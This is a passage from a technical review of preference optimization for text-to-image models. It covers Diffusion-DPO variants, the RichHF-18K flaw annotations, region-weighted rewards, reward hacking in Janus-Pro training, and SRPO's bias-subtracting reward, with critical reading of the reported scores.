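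*InPO* (2025) reports average automatic scores for images generated from Pick-a-Pic prompts, a rough measure of how much Diffusion-DPO changed SDXL. SDXL's PickScore rose from 22.16 to 22.63, which corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula. PickScore is hardly an independent measure, though, because it was trained on choices made in the same web application that supplied Diffusion-DPO's training data. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, also rose, from 36.1 to 37.4. A separate aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, stayed at about 6.0.

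Fine-tuning SDXL on only the preferred images did much worse, and its PickScore fell to 21.00 and its aesthetic score to 5.65. Many of those images came from older generators, so SDXL was presumably learning to copy pictures worse than its own. Diffusion-DPO used comparisons between images of similar origin, and a model can learn from the difference between the preferred and rejected images even if both are worse than its usual output.

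### Keeping the noise that produced each image

Diffusion-DPO's substitute paths suit flow-matching models especially poorly, because these models follow a nearly straight line from each starting noise pattern to one particular image. If a model generated a portrait from noise pattern A, Diffusion-DPO may mix that portrait with an unrelated pattern B and train on the result, even though the model would have turned B into a different picture.

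Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, store the original noise with each image. They mix the image with its own noise, using the straight-line formula, to get an intermediate stage. The loss is otherwise much the same as before, but it uses the error in predicting the direction from image to noise instead of the noise itself. The earlier *InPO* addressed the same problem by running the generator backwards to estimate the noise behind a finished image. Storing the noise is simpler, but it rules out existing datasets such as Pick-a-Pic, which don't include the noise.

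Lu and colleagues therefore generated new pairs from 20,000 prompts, using the model they wanted to train. They report consistent gains for two flow-matching models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with far less computing than Diffusion-DPO. A version of the Human Preference Score, rather than a person, picked the winner of each pair, and the size of the winner's lead affected how strongly the pair counted. Training will not correct any flaw that this reward model fails to detect, even if the method reconstructs the path accurately.

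### Getting by with fewer human choices

He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, trained a model on 50,000 random human-labeled pairs from the second version of Pick-a-Pic, about 6% of the total, and then let the model label its own images. For each new prompt, the model generated eight images. It scored each image by the quantity in the Diffusion-DPO loss, which is how much lower the model's denoising error on that image was than the original model's, averaged over 10 random draws of noise. The best and worst of the eight became a new preference pair. Each round of training also included some of the human-labeled pairs to stop the model from drifting.

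The results for SDXL on Pick-a-Pic prompts were:

| Average score | SDXL | 50,000 human pairs | Plus two self-labelled rounds | Diffusion-DPO, about 850,000 human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.13 | 22.40 | 22.51 | 22.59 |
| ImageReward | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Human Preference Score v2 | 26.80 | 27.08 | 27.32 | 27.27 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.04 | 6.04 | 6.16 | 6.02 |

Perhaps the most surprising result is in the third column, where 50,000 human pairs alone produced roughly 60% to 75% of the full dataset's gain on the first three scores. Pick-a-Pic is repetitive, so much of the remaining data may add little. The self-labelled rounds then brought the model level with Diffusion-DPO or slightly ahead of it, except on PickScore. He and colleagues also claim better "texture and textual detail", but they base this on example pictures, and none of the four scores measures generated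 detail. A model that grades its own pictures also gets no new information about flaws that the first 50,000 choices didn't train it to detect.

Another way to save human effort is to have an AI model label most of the pairs. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) compared a model trained entirely on human labels with one trained on 25% human labels and 75% labels from Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. Human raters, who didn't know which model had made which image, preferred the all-human model on visual quality, fit to the prompt and overall preference. Correcting for bias in the AI labels narrowed the gap. The corrected model's images beat those from the uncorrected mixture in 57.3% of comparisons on visual quality and 54.1% on overall preference, although raters still slightly preferred the all-human model overall. AI labels worked at least as well as human ones for reducing hallucination,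 where a labeller can check one claim at a time, but they are evidently a weaker substitute when the task is to judge which picture people will like.

### Choosing which prompts to train on

Newer methods generate new images throughout training, which takes up much of the training time. *SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026) reports that generating and scoring images took about 56% of the time in its experiments. Some of that time is wasted, because if every image for "a red apple" is equally good, there is no better image to prefer and the model learns almost nothing from the prompt.

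SPROUT predicts which prompts are worth training on before the model generates any images. After each round, it records how much each prompt's images changed the generator's weights, measured by the size of the gradient. A small model learns to predict this from the prompt's wording alone, so it can also rate prompts the generator has never used. Prompts with a high predicted value are more likely to enter the next round, but every prompt keeps some chance of being chosen, which preserves variety.

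The researchers tested SPROUT with DGPO, a method that combines Diffusion-DPO's denoising errors with the group comparisons of GRPO. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old and fairly weak model, and the reward was an automatic check of whether the picture matched the prompt. Training with SPROUT needed about 44% as many rounds to reach the final score of random prompt selection. The advantage also appeared on four reward models not used in training, including PickScore and ImageReward. No people judged the images. A large gradient shows only that a prompt changed the model a lot, so a prompt on which the reward is often wrong could look as valuable as one that teaches the model something useful.

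## RichHF-18K: marking the flaws in generated images

When a user picks one of two generated images, the choice doesn't show what was wrong with the other one, and Diffusion-DPO applies each choice evenly across the whole picture. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced RichHF-18K, a dataset that shows where the flaws are. The team, led by Google Research, had raters click on the faulty parts of about 18,000 images, mark the words of the prompt that each image got wrong, and give each image four scores. The images came from Pick-a-Pic, where the team had found that only about 10% of images were free of artifacts.

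### Clicks, words and scores

The 27 raters looked for two kinds of flaw. An implausible region contains an artifact, such as a distorted face, an extra or missing limb, a warped object, garbled lettering or excessive blur. A misaligned region contradicts the prompt. If the prompt asks for a yellow cat and the cat is black, the rater clicks on the cat and on the word "yellow". If the image has no cat, there is nothing in it to click on, so the rater marks only the word "cat".

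Raters scored the image after marking its flaws, so that the scores would reflect them. They rated plausibility, fit to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality, each from 1 to 5.

Annotating the images took about 3,000 hours. With three raters per image, that is about ten minutes per image and a little over three minutes per rater, far longer than it takes to pick the better of two pictures. For image generators, *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024) reports that detailed feedback can produce a worse reward model than simple choices for the same budget, though detailed feedback helped in controlled settings where the relevant attributes were known.

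### How three raters' clicks become one heatmap

Each click stands for a disc whose radius is one-twentieth of the image's height, which covers about 0.8% of a square image. Raters knew the size of the disc and could cover a larger flaw with several clicks. The researchers chose clicks over boxes because clicks are much faster. The heatmap is the average of the three raters' discs:

$$H(p) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} m_j(p)$$

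Here $p$ is a pixel, and $m_j(p)$ is 1 if it lies inside one of rater $j$'s discs and 0 otherwise. Suppose all three raters click on the pianist's sixth finger, and one also clicks on the lettering on the shop window. The heatmap is 1 where the three discs on the finger overlap, ⅓ on the lettering, and 0 outside all the discs. A high value means that the raters agreed there was a flaw, not necessarily that the flaw is serious.

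The researchers also averaged the scores and used a majority vote to decide which words to mark. For about 85% of images, the raters' scores were within one point of each other. The researchers noticed that raters marked hands and faces more often than necessary. These are the worst parts of many Pick-a-Pic images, but people also look at them more closely. Liang and colleagues repeatedly reminded the raters of this and considered the remaining problem minor.

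### Predicting the marks

Liang and colleagues trained a model on 16,000 of the images to predict all of this feedback from an image and its prompt. The model combines an image encoder with a text encoder and has separate output layers for the heatmaps, the scores and the words. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted heatmaps and scores and the raters' averages. The model predicts the words by outputting the prompt with a tag added to each word that doesn't match the image.

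On about 1,000 unseen images, the correlation between predicted and human heatmaps was 0.56 for artifacts but only 0.21 for misalignment, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers suspect that raters disagreed about where to click for problems such as a missing object. Raters had marked 61% of the words the model tagged, but the model found only 34% of all the words they marked.

Its scores were better, and the comparison with PickScore is the main argument for this kind of feedback:

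| Correlation with raters' scores | Plausibility | Aesthetics | Fit to prompt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on RichHF-18K | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Liang and colleagues' predictor | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

PickScore's ratings had essentially no relation to how plausible the raters found an image, so a generator trained to raise PickScore could get higher scores without drawing better hands.

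The test puts PickScore at a disadvantage, however, because it measures correlation across many prompts, and PickScore learned only to compare images for the same prompt. The new predictor also had the advantage of learning from the same group of raters. But the same difficulty applied in every column, and PickScore still reached 0.35 for fit to the prompt, so the mixture of prompts probably doesn't explain the whole result. A fairer test would check how often PickScore gives the higher score to the more plausible of two images for the same prompt, but Liang and colleagues did not report this.

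### Two uses: better training images and repainting

The researchers first used the predictor to improve Muse, a Google text-to-image model that fills in image tokens instead of removing noise. Muse generated eight images for each of 12,564 prompts. The researchers kept the best of each eight if its predicted plausibility was above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, then trained Muse on the images they had kept.

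Six people compared images from the old and new versions of Muse for 100 other prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged plausibility only:

| Fine-tuned Muse compared with the original | Share of 600 judgements |
|---|---|
| Much better | 21.5% |
| Slightly better | 30.3% |
| About the same | 31.3% |
| Slightly worse | 12.7% |
| Much worse | 4.2% |

The new version was better in 52% of judgements and worse in 17%. This is direct human evidence that feedback can reduce artifacts. It is also encouraging that a predictor trained on Stable Diffusion's images worked on a quite different generator. But the procedure used only the plausibility score, not the heatmaps, so the result supports asking raters about plausibility separately but doesn't show whether asking them where the flaws are also helps. The study had no version of Muse trained on randomly chosen images or on the images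 PickScore scored highest, so it doesn't show how much the choice of score mattered.

The second use, repainting, did use the heatmaps. The predictor produces a heatmap of the implausible regions in a finished image, and a program turns the brightest parts into a mask and enlarges it slightly. Muse then redraws everything inside the mask several times, and the version with the highest predicted plausibility is kept. The redrawn regions look clearly better in the published examples, but Liang and colleagues gave no success rate or human comparison. Repainting also leaves the generator unchanged, so the next picture may need the same repair.

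### Training only the faulty regions

Liang and colleagues suggested that later work could use the heatmaps in training. *Focus-N-Fix* (Xing, Saha and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same Google researchers, used them to keep training from changing parts of a picture that were already good. In its example of a stop sign "out in the middle of nowhere", ordinary training on an artifact reward produced an entirely different picture from the same prompt and starting noise.

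Focus-N-Fix first generates a picture $\hat{I}_0$ with the original model and predicts a mask $M$, which is 1 in the faulty regions and 0 elsewhere. The model in training then generates its own picture $\hat{I}$ from the same noise. Training maximizes

$$r(\hat{I}, c) - \beta\,\big\lVert (1 - M) \odot (\hat{I}_0 - \hat{I}) \big\rVert$$

where $r$ is the reward for prompt $c$, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since $1 - M$ is 0 inside the mask, the model can change a malformed hand freely but pays for changing the background. After training, it needs no mask. Xing and colleagues included a study with human judges, and report fewer artifacts with little or no loss of other qualities. Their generator was Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022.

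Errors in the heatmaps carry over into any reward based on them. *DiffDoctor* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports two problems with RichHF-18K. Its discs are all the same size, so they often cover areas without flaws or miss part of a flaw. More seriously, hands in the dataset are so often malformed that a detector trained on it learns to flag every hand, even a correct one. Training against such a detector would presumably teach a generator to hide hands rather than draw them properly.

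Wang and colleagues expanded RichHF-18K with real photographs, 2,000 difficult generated images labelled by hand, and about a million images labelled by their detector. Real photographs contain no generated artifacts, so anything a detector flags in them is a false alarm. A detector based on RichHF-18K alone scored 6.1 on their measure of these false alarms. The score fell to 1.6 when they added the photographs, 0.5 when they also added the hand-labelled images, and 0.4 with all three additions.

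They then trained the generator to lower the detector's estimate at every pixel, passing gradients back through the detector and the last few denoising steps. According to Wang and colleagues, the generator then produced fewer artifacts on new prompts, but too much training made the images worse, much as in reward hacking. They limited the damage by mixing in ordinary training on real images.

### ImageDoctor: a different reward for each part of a picture

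In *ImageDoctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a new predictor from a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It first draws boxes around possible flaws, then writes out its reasoning, and finally produces the same four scores and two heatmaps. To teach it to reason, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write explanations that fitted the human annotations in RichHF-18K. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding boxes, scores and heatmaps that matched the annotations.

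ImageDoctor's average correlation with the raters' scores was 0.74, compared with 0.59 for Liang and colleagues' predictor. Most of this gain came from scoring how well images fit the prompt, where the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.81. For plausibility, it rose only from 0.69 to 0.73. The newer model was hardly better at locating artifacts, as the correlation for its heatmaps was 0.57, compared with 0.56. Part of the reason may be the data, which Guo and colleagues describe as somewhat outdated because it comes mostly from older generators.

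They used the heatmaps to extend Flow-GRPO, which gives every pixel of an image the same advantage. Their version, DenseFlow-GRPO, adds a reward for each position to the reward for the whole image:

$$R_D(x, c, h, w) = R(x, c) + R_P(x, c, h, w)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $c$ is the prompt, and $h$ and $w$ give a pixel's position. $R$ comes from the predicted scores and $R_P$ from the heatmaps. The algorithm calculates the advantage as before, but separately at each position, by comparing the group's images at that position. Each pixel has its own probability in a denoising step, so training can make one part of a picture more likely and another part less likely.

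As an invented example, suppose the portrait that wins for its light despite a malformed left hand scores 0.8 overall, and three other portraits score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Flow-GRPO gives the winning portrait an advantage of 1.34 everywhere, so training reinforces the hand along with the light. If the heatmap subtracts 0.6 at the hand and nothing elsewhere, the four rewards at that position become 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The portrait's advantage falls to −1.60 there and stays at 1.34 in the rest of the picture. However, the algorithm may be comparing the hand with a curtain or a piano, because the other portraits don't necessarily have a hand at that position.

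Guo and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several rewards and measured the results with three automatic scores:

| Reward used in training | ImageReward | CLIP score | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.951 | 2.903 |
| PickScore | 1.002 | 0.941 | 2.940 |
| Scores from Liang and colleagues' predictor | 0.879 | 0.944 | 2.921 |
| ImageDoctor's scores | 1.029 | 0.956 | 2.960 |
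| ImageDoctor's scores and heatmaps | 1.100 | 0.969 | 3.000 |

The paper's abstract reports a 10% improvement over ordinary rewards, which matches the rise in ImageReward from 1.002 to 1.100. The gain over ImageDoctor's scores alone is 7%, which is a fairer measure of what the heatmaps add.

No people judged these images, and none of the three measures is specific to artifacts. The third row suggests that this matters, because PickScore, whose correlation with plausibility is only 0.01, was a better training reward on two of the three measures than a predictor with a correlation of 0.69, and only slightly worse on the CLIP score. Either the predictor is a poor reward despite its accuracy, or the measures barely reflect plausible detail. The claim that DenseFlow-GRPO removes local artifacts depends on example pictures, as did the claim for repainting. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image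 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since added a dedicated artifact score, ArtifactReward, to the usual rewards.

### Turning criticism into editing instructions

Feedback can also specify what to change. RLHF-V's annotators did this for text by rewriting the wrong words, and *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates a similar process for images. LLaVA-Critic, a vision-language model, writes a critique of an image. Qwen2.5-VL, another vision-language model, turns the critique into a few short instructions, such as changing a red dog to yellow. The instructions are then carried out by an editing program based on ControlNet, which keeps a new image close to an existing one.

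The original and edited images form a preference pair. ImageReward scored the edited image higher in only about 60% of cases. In the rest, the researchers kept the pair but marked the original as preferred.

They also tested which kind of feedback produced the best instructions. GPT-4o wrote instructions from RichHF-18K's heatmaps and marked words, LLaVA-Critic's text, its own critique, or the image and prompt alone. LLaVA-Critic's text led to the highest-scoring edits. GPT-4o's own critique led to lower-scoring edits than no critique.

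Zhao and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO:

| Training pairs | ImageReward | PickScore | Human Preference Score v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.173 | 20.33 | 0.2622 |
| 100,000 human choices | 0.278 | 20.66 | 0.2650 |
| 200,000 human choices | 0.364 | 20.74 | 0.2657 |
| 100,000 human choices, then 100,000 edited pairs | 0.440 | 20.75 | 0.2663 |

The edited pairs look better than a second set of 100,000 human choices mainly on ImageReward, which was also used to pick the winner in every edited pair. The other two scores barely differ. For SDXL, adding edited pairs to human choices raised ImageReward from 0.918 to 0.935 and lowered PickScore from 21.92 to 21.89. The final evaluation used only reward models, with no human comparison. The critiques also dealt with mismatches between image and prompt, so this method would correct a dog of the wrong colour more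 readily than a sixth finger that the prompt never mentioned.

### Giving some regions more weight

Another approach keeps the preference pair but makes some parts of the picture count more. *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of images that differ in one respect. AI models described a generated image, changed one detail of the description, and edited the image to match. A picture of a red ball and a blue cube might become one of a blue ball and a red cube. The dataset has 57,474 original and 94,502 edited images.

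The method, BiDPO, compares captions as well as images. Training teaches the generator to remove noise from each picture more accurately with its own caption than with the other picture's. In the loss, the edited region has a weight of 1 and the rest of the image 0.5, so a region that covers 10% of the picture gets 18% of the total weight. The researchers did not use this weighting for counts and positions, which depend on the whole picture.

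They tested the parts of the method on SDXL with three benchmarks of how well images match complex prompts:

| Overall score | T2I-CompBench | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 43.6 | 53.3 | 73.4 |
| DPO on the images only | 45.6 | 53.0 | 75.7 |
| BiDPO without region weights | 53.1 | 60.7 | 77.5 |
| BiDPO with region weights | 54.4 | 62.1 | 78.8 |

The region weights added between 1.3 and 1.4 points on each benchmark, much less than the paired captions did. As with RLHF-V's extra weight on corrected words, the gain was probably small because the two outputs in each pair were already nearly identical outside the edited part. Region weights might matter more for pairs like Pick-a-Pic's, in which everything differs. The evaluation used only automatic benchmarks, which test objects, colours and relations, not artifacts.

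### Finding the important regions without annotation

Pick-a-Pic has no marked regions, so *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from each pair of images. Its example is a prompt for a robot with the number 42 on its chest. One image may win because its "42" is legible, although the two images also differ in pose, lighting and background.

ToPO adds the same noise to both images and measures how well the frozen reference model removes it at each location:

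$$D(s) = \big|\, e_{\mathrm{ref}}^{w}(s) - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^{l}(s) \,\big|$$

Here $s$ is a location, and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}^{w}(s)$ and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}^{l}(s)$ are the model's denoising errors there for the preferred and rejected images. If the errors are 0.1 and 0.4, $D$ is 0.3, regardless of which image was preferred. The human choice still decides the direction of training, and $D$ affects only where that choice applies. The method measures $D$ at four noise levels, so it can also give more weight to the stages of denoising where the images differ most.

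Two images made from different noise differ almost everywhere, so $D$ alone would also pick out the background. ToPO therefore uses the generator's cross-attention, which links each word of the prompt to the parts of the image it influences. It gives more weight to regions linked to words that the two images seem to depict differently, such as "42". In a test with 300 controlled cases, words for the relevant colour, shape or texture got 26% to 40% more weight than other words. Words for counts and positions got no extra weight.

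ToPO is therefore suited to details that the prompt specifies. Raters' clicks can capture a wider range of flaws, including errors in details that few prompts specify, such as the number of fingers on a pianist's hand. ToPO might still give weight to a malformed hand because the prompt includes the word "pianist", but it would tend to discount a warped lamp in the background that the prompt doesn't mention.

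Two control runs with Stable Diffusion 1.5 give some idea of how much the choice of regions matters. The full method reached a PickScore of 21.54, compared with 21.24 for equal weights everywhere and 21.38 for the same weights in random places. Random placement thus kept almost half of the full method's gain over equal weights. On ImageReward, random placement scored 0.741, below equal weights at 0.769 and the full method at 0.812. Correct placement seems to help, but these are single runs, and the size of the effect differs between the two scores.

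*STAR* (2026) also uses the prompt to find important regions, but it trains with reinforcement learning and uses PickScore as the reward. One heatmap for all the key parts of the prompt worked as well as a separate heatmap for each. The heatmap only determines where in the image the reward applies, so *STAR* still depends on PickScore to give better pictures higher scores.

Xu and colleagues did use people as final judges. Sixteen participants compared SDXL images for 300 prompts without knowing which method had made them, and could declare a tie. They chose ToPO over Diffusion-DPO in 63.3% of comparisons for overall preference, 70.7% for visual appeal and 65.3% for fit to the prompt. Despite the result for visual appeal, ToPO's automatic aesthetic score was slightly lower than Diffusion-DPO's, averaging 5.355 against 5.370 in three matched SDXL training runs. Participants weren't asked about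 artifacts, so we can't tell from their votes whether ToPO drew better hands.

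## Janus-Pro: higher scores and more distorted images

If the usual scores barely reflect artifacts, training on them could raise the scores while hands and limbs stay malformed or get worse. Yunqi Hong and colleagues looked for this effect in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026). They trained Janus-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek that can interpret and generate images, under four reward settings while tracking a range of other scores.

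### What each reward did to the pictures

The four settings were:

- the Human Preference Score (HPS), a reward model built from people's choices between images
- Grounding DINO, an object detector, which checks whether the objects named in the prompt are there
- a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and the detector together

Training lasted about 3,000 steps. For HPS alone, the published curves stop at 1,200 steps because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

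Each reward mostly improved the scores most similar to it. Training with HPS as the reward raised HPS and an automatic aesthetic score but lowered the scores for correct objects and fit to the prompt. Training with the detector or the prompt-matching model did the reverse. PickScore did not rise consistently in any setting, even with HPS as the reward, although PickScore and HPS were both trained on human choices. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains.

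HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, often so saturated that the scene looked unreal, and adding the detector didn't fix this. The detector and the prompt-matching model led to simpler scenes with the requested objects in the middle, which made the objects easy to detect but the scenes less varied and less realistic. All four settings produced structural artifacts, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

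Hong and colleagues show these artifacts in example pictures but don't count how often they occurred. Their main examples also leave out the untrained model, so they can't show whether training added the distortions or only failed to remove them.

### A test with 202 pairs

The researchers then tested the scores directly. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one visibly flawed picture for the same prompt, and recorded which picture each model scored higher. A tie counts as half correct:

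| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Prompt-matching model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

HPS did no better than chance. The aesthetic score and MANIQA, another measure of image quality, did worse, with MANIQA giving the flawed picture the higher score in 122 pairs. The detector usually gave both pictures the same score, presumably because a distorted object, such as a bent tennis racket, is still recognisable. In the 59 pairs where its scores differed, it was right 46 times.

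One of the published pairs, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", shows what this means for training:

| | Clean image | Flawed image |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.227 | 0.290 |
| Object detector | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Prompt-matching model | 0.60 | 1.00 |

If a group-relative update used only these two pictures, the flawed one would get an advantage of 1 and the clean one −1 under both HPS and the prompt-matching model. Under the detector, both would get zero. With only two pictures, how far one outscores the other doesn't affect the advantages, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

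A reward with near-chance accuracy puts almost no pressure on the model to avoid the flaw. In 100 such pairs, HPS would push the model away from the flawed picture about 53 times and towards it about 47 times, a net push of 6. A reward with 80% accuracy would give a net push of 60. But training consistently favours any feature that reliably raises HPS, such as vivid colour. If the easiest way to make a picture more colourful also bends a limb, the reward does almost nothing to prevent it.

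### A reward for clean images

To discourage artifacts, Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from about 200 labelled images, some clean and some with artifacts. They searched for the best way to ask an existing model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about artifacts, rather than training a new one. They started with the question of whether the image had any unrealistic artifacts. In each round, a program collected images the model had misclassified, used a language model to criticise and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that best predicted the human labels. One of the resulting prompts mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

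The reward comes from the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no":

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the reward is 0.75. ArtifactReward gave the clean handbag picture 0.79 and the flawed one 0.44. It was 80% accurate on the 202 pairs, but that figure is too high if the pairs overlap with the images used to tune the question. The paper does not specify whether they do.

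The researchers then added ArtifactReward to each setting. GPT-4o graded the results on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some background knowledge:

| Reward used in training | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
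| Detector | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| Prompt matching | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| Prompt matching + ArtifactReward | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| HPS + detector | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Realism rose in every setting for both the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro. The aesthetic grade fell whenever the reward included HPS, and changed little or rose in most other settings. Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to less exaggerated colour, which fits this pattern.

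The realism scores in the second row don't fit their account well. They describe images from the HPS-trained models as unrealistic, yet training on HPS alone raised the smaller model's realism from 0.355 to 0.452, and all four original settings raised it. The larger model started higher, at 0.547, and HPS lowered it to 0.475. On a second benchmark, the perception score, which covers clarity, authenticity and aesthetics, similarly rose from 0.406 to 0.424 for the smaller model under HPS and fell slightly from 0.439 to 0.436 for the larger.

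These results can be reconciled with the example pictures. The small model's images were poor before training, so training could make them look more realistic overall and still leave an extra arm. GPT-4o may also overlook such errors. A third measure, which focuses on how faithful an image is to reality, fell slightly under HPS for both sizes, from 0.764 to 0.757 and from 0.869 to 0.854, then rose to 0.930 and 1.068 with ArtifactReward. The evidence that HPS training makes images less realistic is therefore reasonable for the larger model and weak for the smaller one. Human ratings of the trained models' pictures would have been the best way to settle the question, but none were collected.

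### The "AI look"

Oversaturated colour is part of what users call the "AI look", along with waxy skin and heavily blurred backgrounds. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls oversaturated textures a known problem in image generation. Black Forest Labs developed this FLUX model with Krea, which sells image-making tools, specifically to avoid the AI look. Krea announced the release of the weights on July 31, 2025.

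Krea blames the look partly on automatic scorers. Its report, as quoted in the essay *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), says that LAION Aesthetics, a widely used scorer, is biased towards pictures of women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Developers often use such scorers to choose training pictures, so a model can acquire these biases before any preference training.

The other cause, according to Krea, is averaging over people. If one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a model trained on both users' choices learns a compromise that satisfies neither. Krea limits this argument to matters of taste, which would include how skin should look. It considers large and varied data helpful for anatomy, lettering and structure, where there is a right answer, so feedback from thousands of people should still help to fix errors such as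 a sixth finger.

Krea therefore trained on a small collection of images chosen to suit a particular style. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of the report, puts the collection at under a million images. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, Krea used its own data for the preference stage because public preference datasets tended to bring back symmetrical compositions and soft textures. Black Forest Labs reports that people preferred the model to earlier open ones and rated it about equal to its closed FLUX1.1 [pro]. We can't tell from these ratings which of Krea's choices made the model good.

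The form of the feedback can also affect texture. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) studied virtual try-on, in which a model draws a person wearing a particular garment. Training on pass-or-fail criteria blurred the fabric, probably because a smooth surface has no pattern errors to penalize. Training on a single overall score increased saturation and contrast instead. Preference rewards can also cause over-sharpening, which *NormGuard* (2026) lists among the effects of training on PickScore or HPS. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a possible cause: reward models may score the noise added during training as if it were fine texture.

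### SRPO: subtracting the reward model's bias

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, provide the human ratings that the Janus-Pro study lacks. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open model from Black Forest Labs, by several methods with HPS as the reward. Ten trained annotators rated the pictures for 500 prompts on a four-level scale, with five annotators per prompt. The last two columns give the share of ratings at the top level, "excellent":

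| Training method | HPS | DeQA | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 4.292 | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 4.299 | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 4.236 | 8.3% | 9.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 4.353 | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 4.373 | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 4.275 | 38.9% | 40.5% |

The first four methods all raised HPS, but none noticeably improved realism and three made it worse. DanceGRPO, which uses group-relative training, often added a glossy finish and bright edges. DeQA, the quality measure that scored 51% on the 202 pairs, gave its two highest scores to methods that people found less realistic than the original model.

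SRPO (semantic relative preference optimization) was the researchers' own method, and it starts from the biases of the reward models. Shen and colleagues report that HPS gives higher scores to reddish pictures, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. These models compare an image with a text, so the researchers score each picture twice, with a different phrase in front of the prompt each time, and subtract:

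$$r(x) = f_{\text{img}}(x) \cdot (C_1 - C_2)$$

Here $f_{\text{img}}(x)$ is the reward model's list of numbers for image $x$. $C_1$ is its list for the prompt with a desired phrase, such as "Realistic photo", and $C_2$ is its list for the prompt with an unwanted phrase, such as "CG Render". If reddening a portrait raised both scores by 0.02, for example, the difference would stay the same, so training would not encourage the red tint. If visible pores raised the first score by 0.01 and lowered the second by 0.01, the difference would grow by 0.02, and training would encourage pores.

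The method also changes which denoising steps learn from the reward. ReFL and DRaFT pass gradients back through only the last steps, which determine texture, so a reward model's bias towards smooth surfaces has its greatest effect there. Shen and colleagues instead add known noise to a finished picture, so they can largely recover the picture with simple algebra from any stage, including early ones. In a test on 200 prompts with PickScore as the reward, annotators picked the most oversaturated, oversmoothed or poorly detailed of three images. They picked images from models trained only on the last quarter of the noise levels far more often.

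Direct-Align in the table is this second part without the subtraction. Its realism rating was only 5.9%, so most of the improvement came from subtracting one score from the other. HPS ended where it began, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen no improvement from SRPO.

The realism rating also covered artifacts, so a higher score could reflect better skin or better hands. Annotators rated the richness of detail as well, but the published results include only realism, aesthetics and overall preference. The method depends on how well the reward model recognises the chosen phrase. "Cyberpunk" is rare in HPS's training data, and training with that word produced grid-like artifacts. Shen and colleagues report that their version of FLUX.1-dev surpassed FLUX.1 Krea on a set of standard prompts. In both projects, the developers chose the look they wanted rather than relying on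 an average of raters' preferences.

### Why adding up rewards isn't enough

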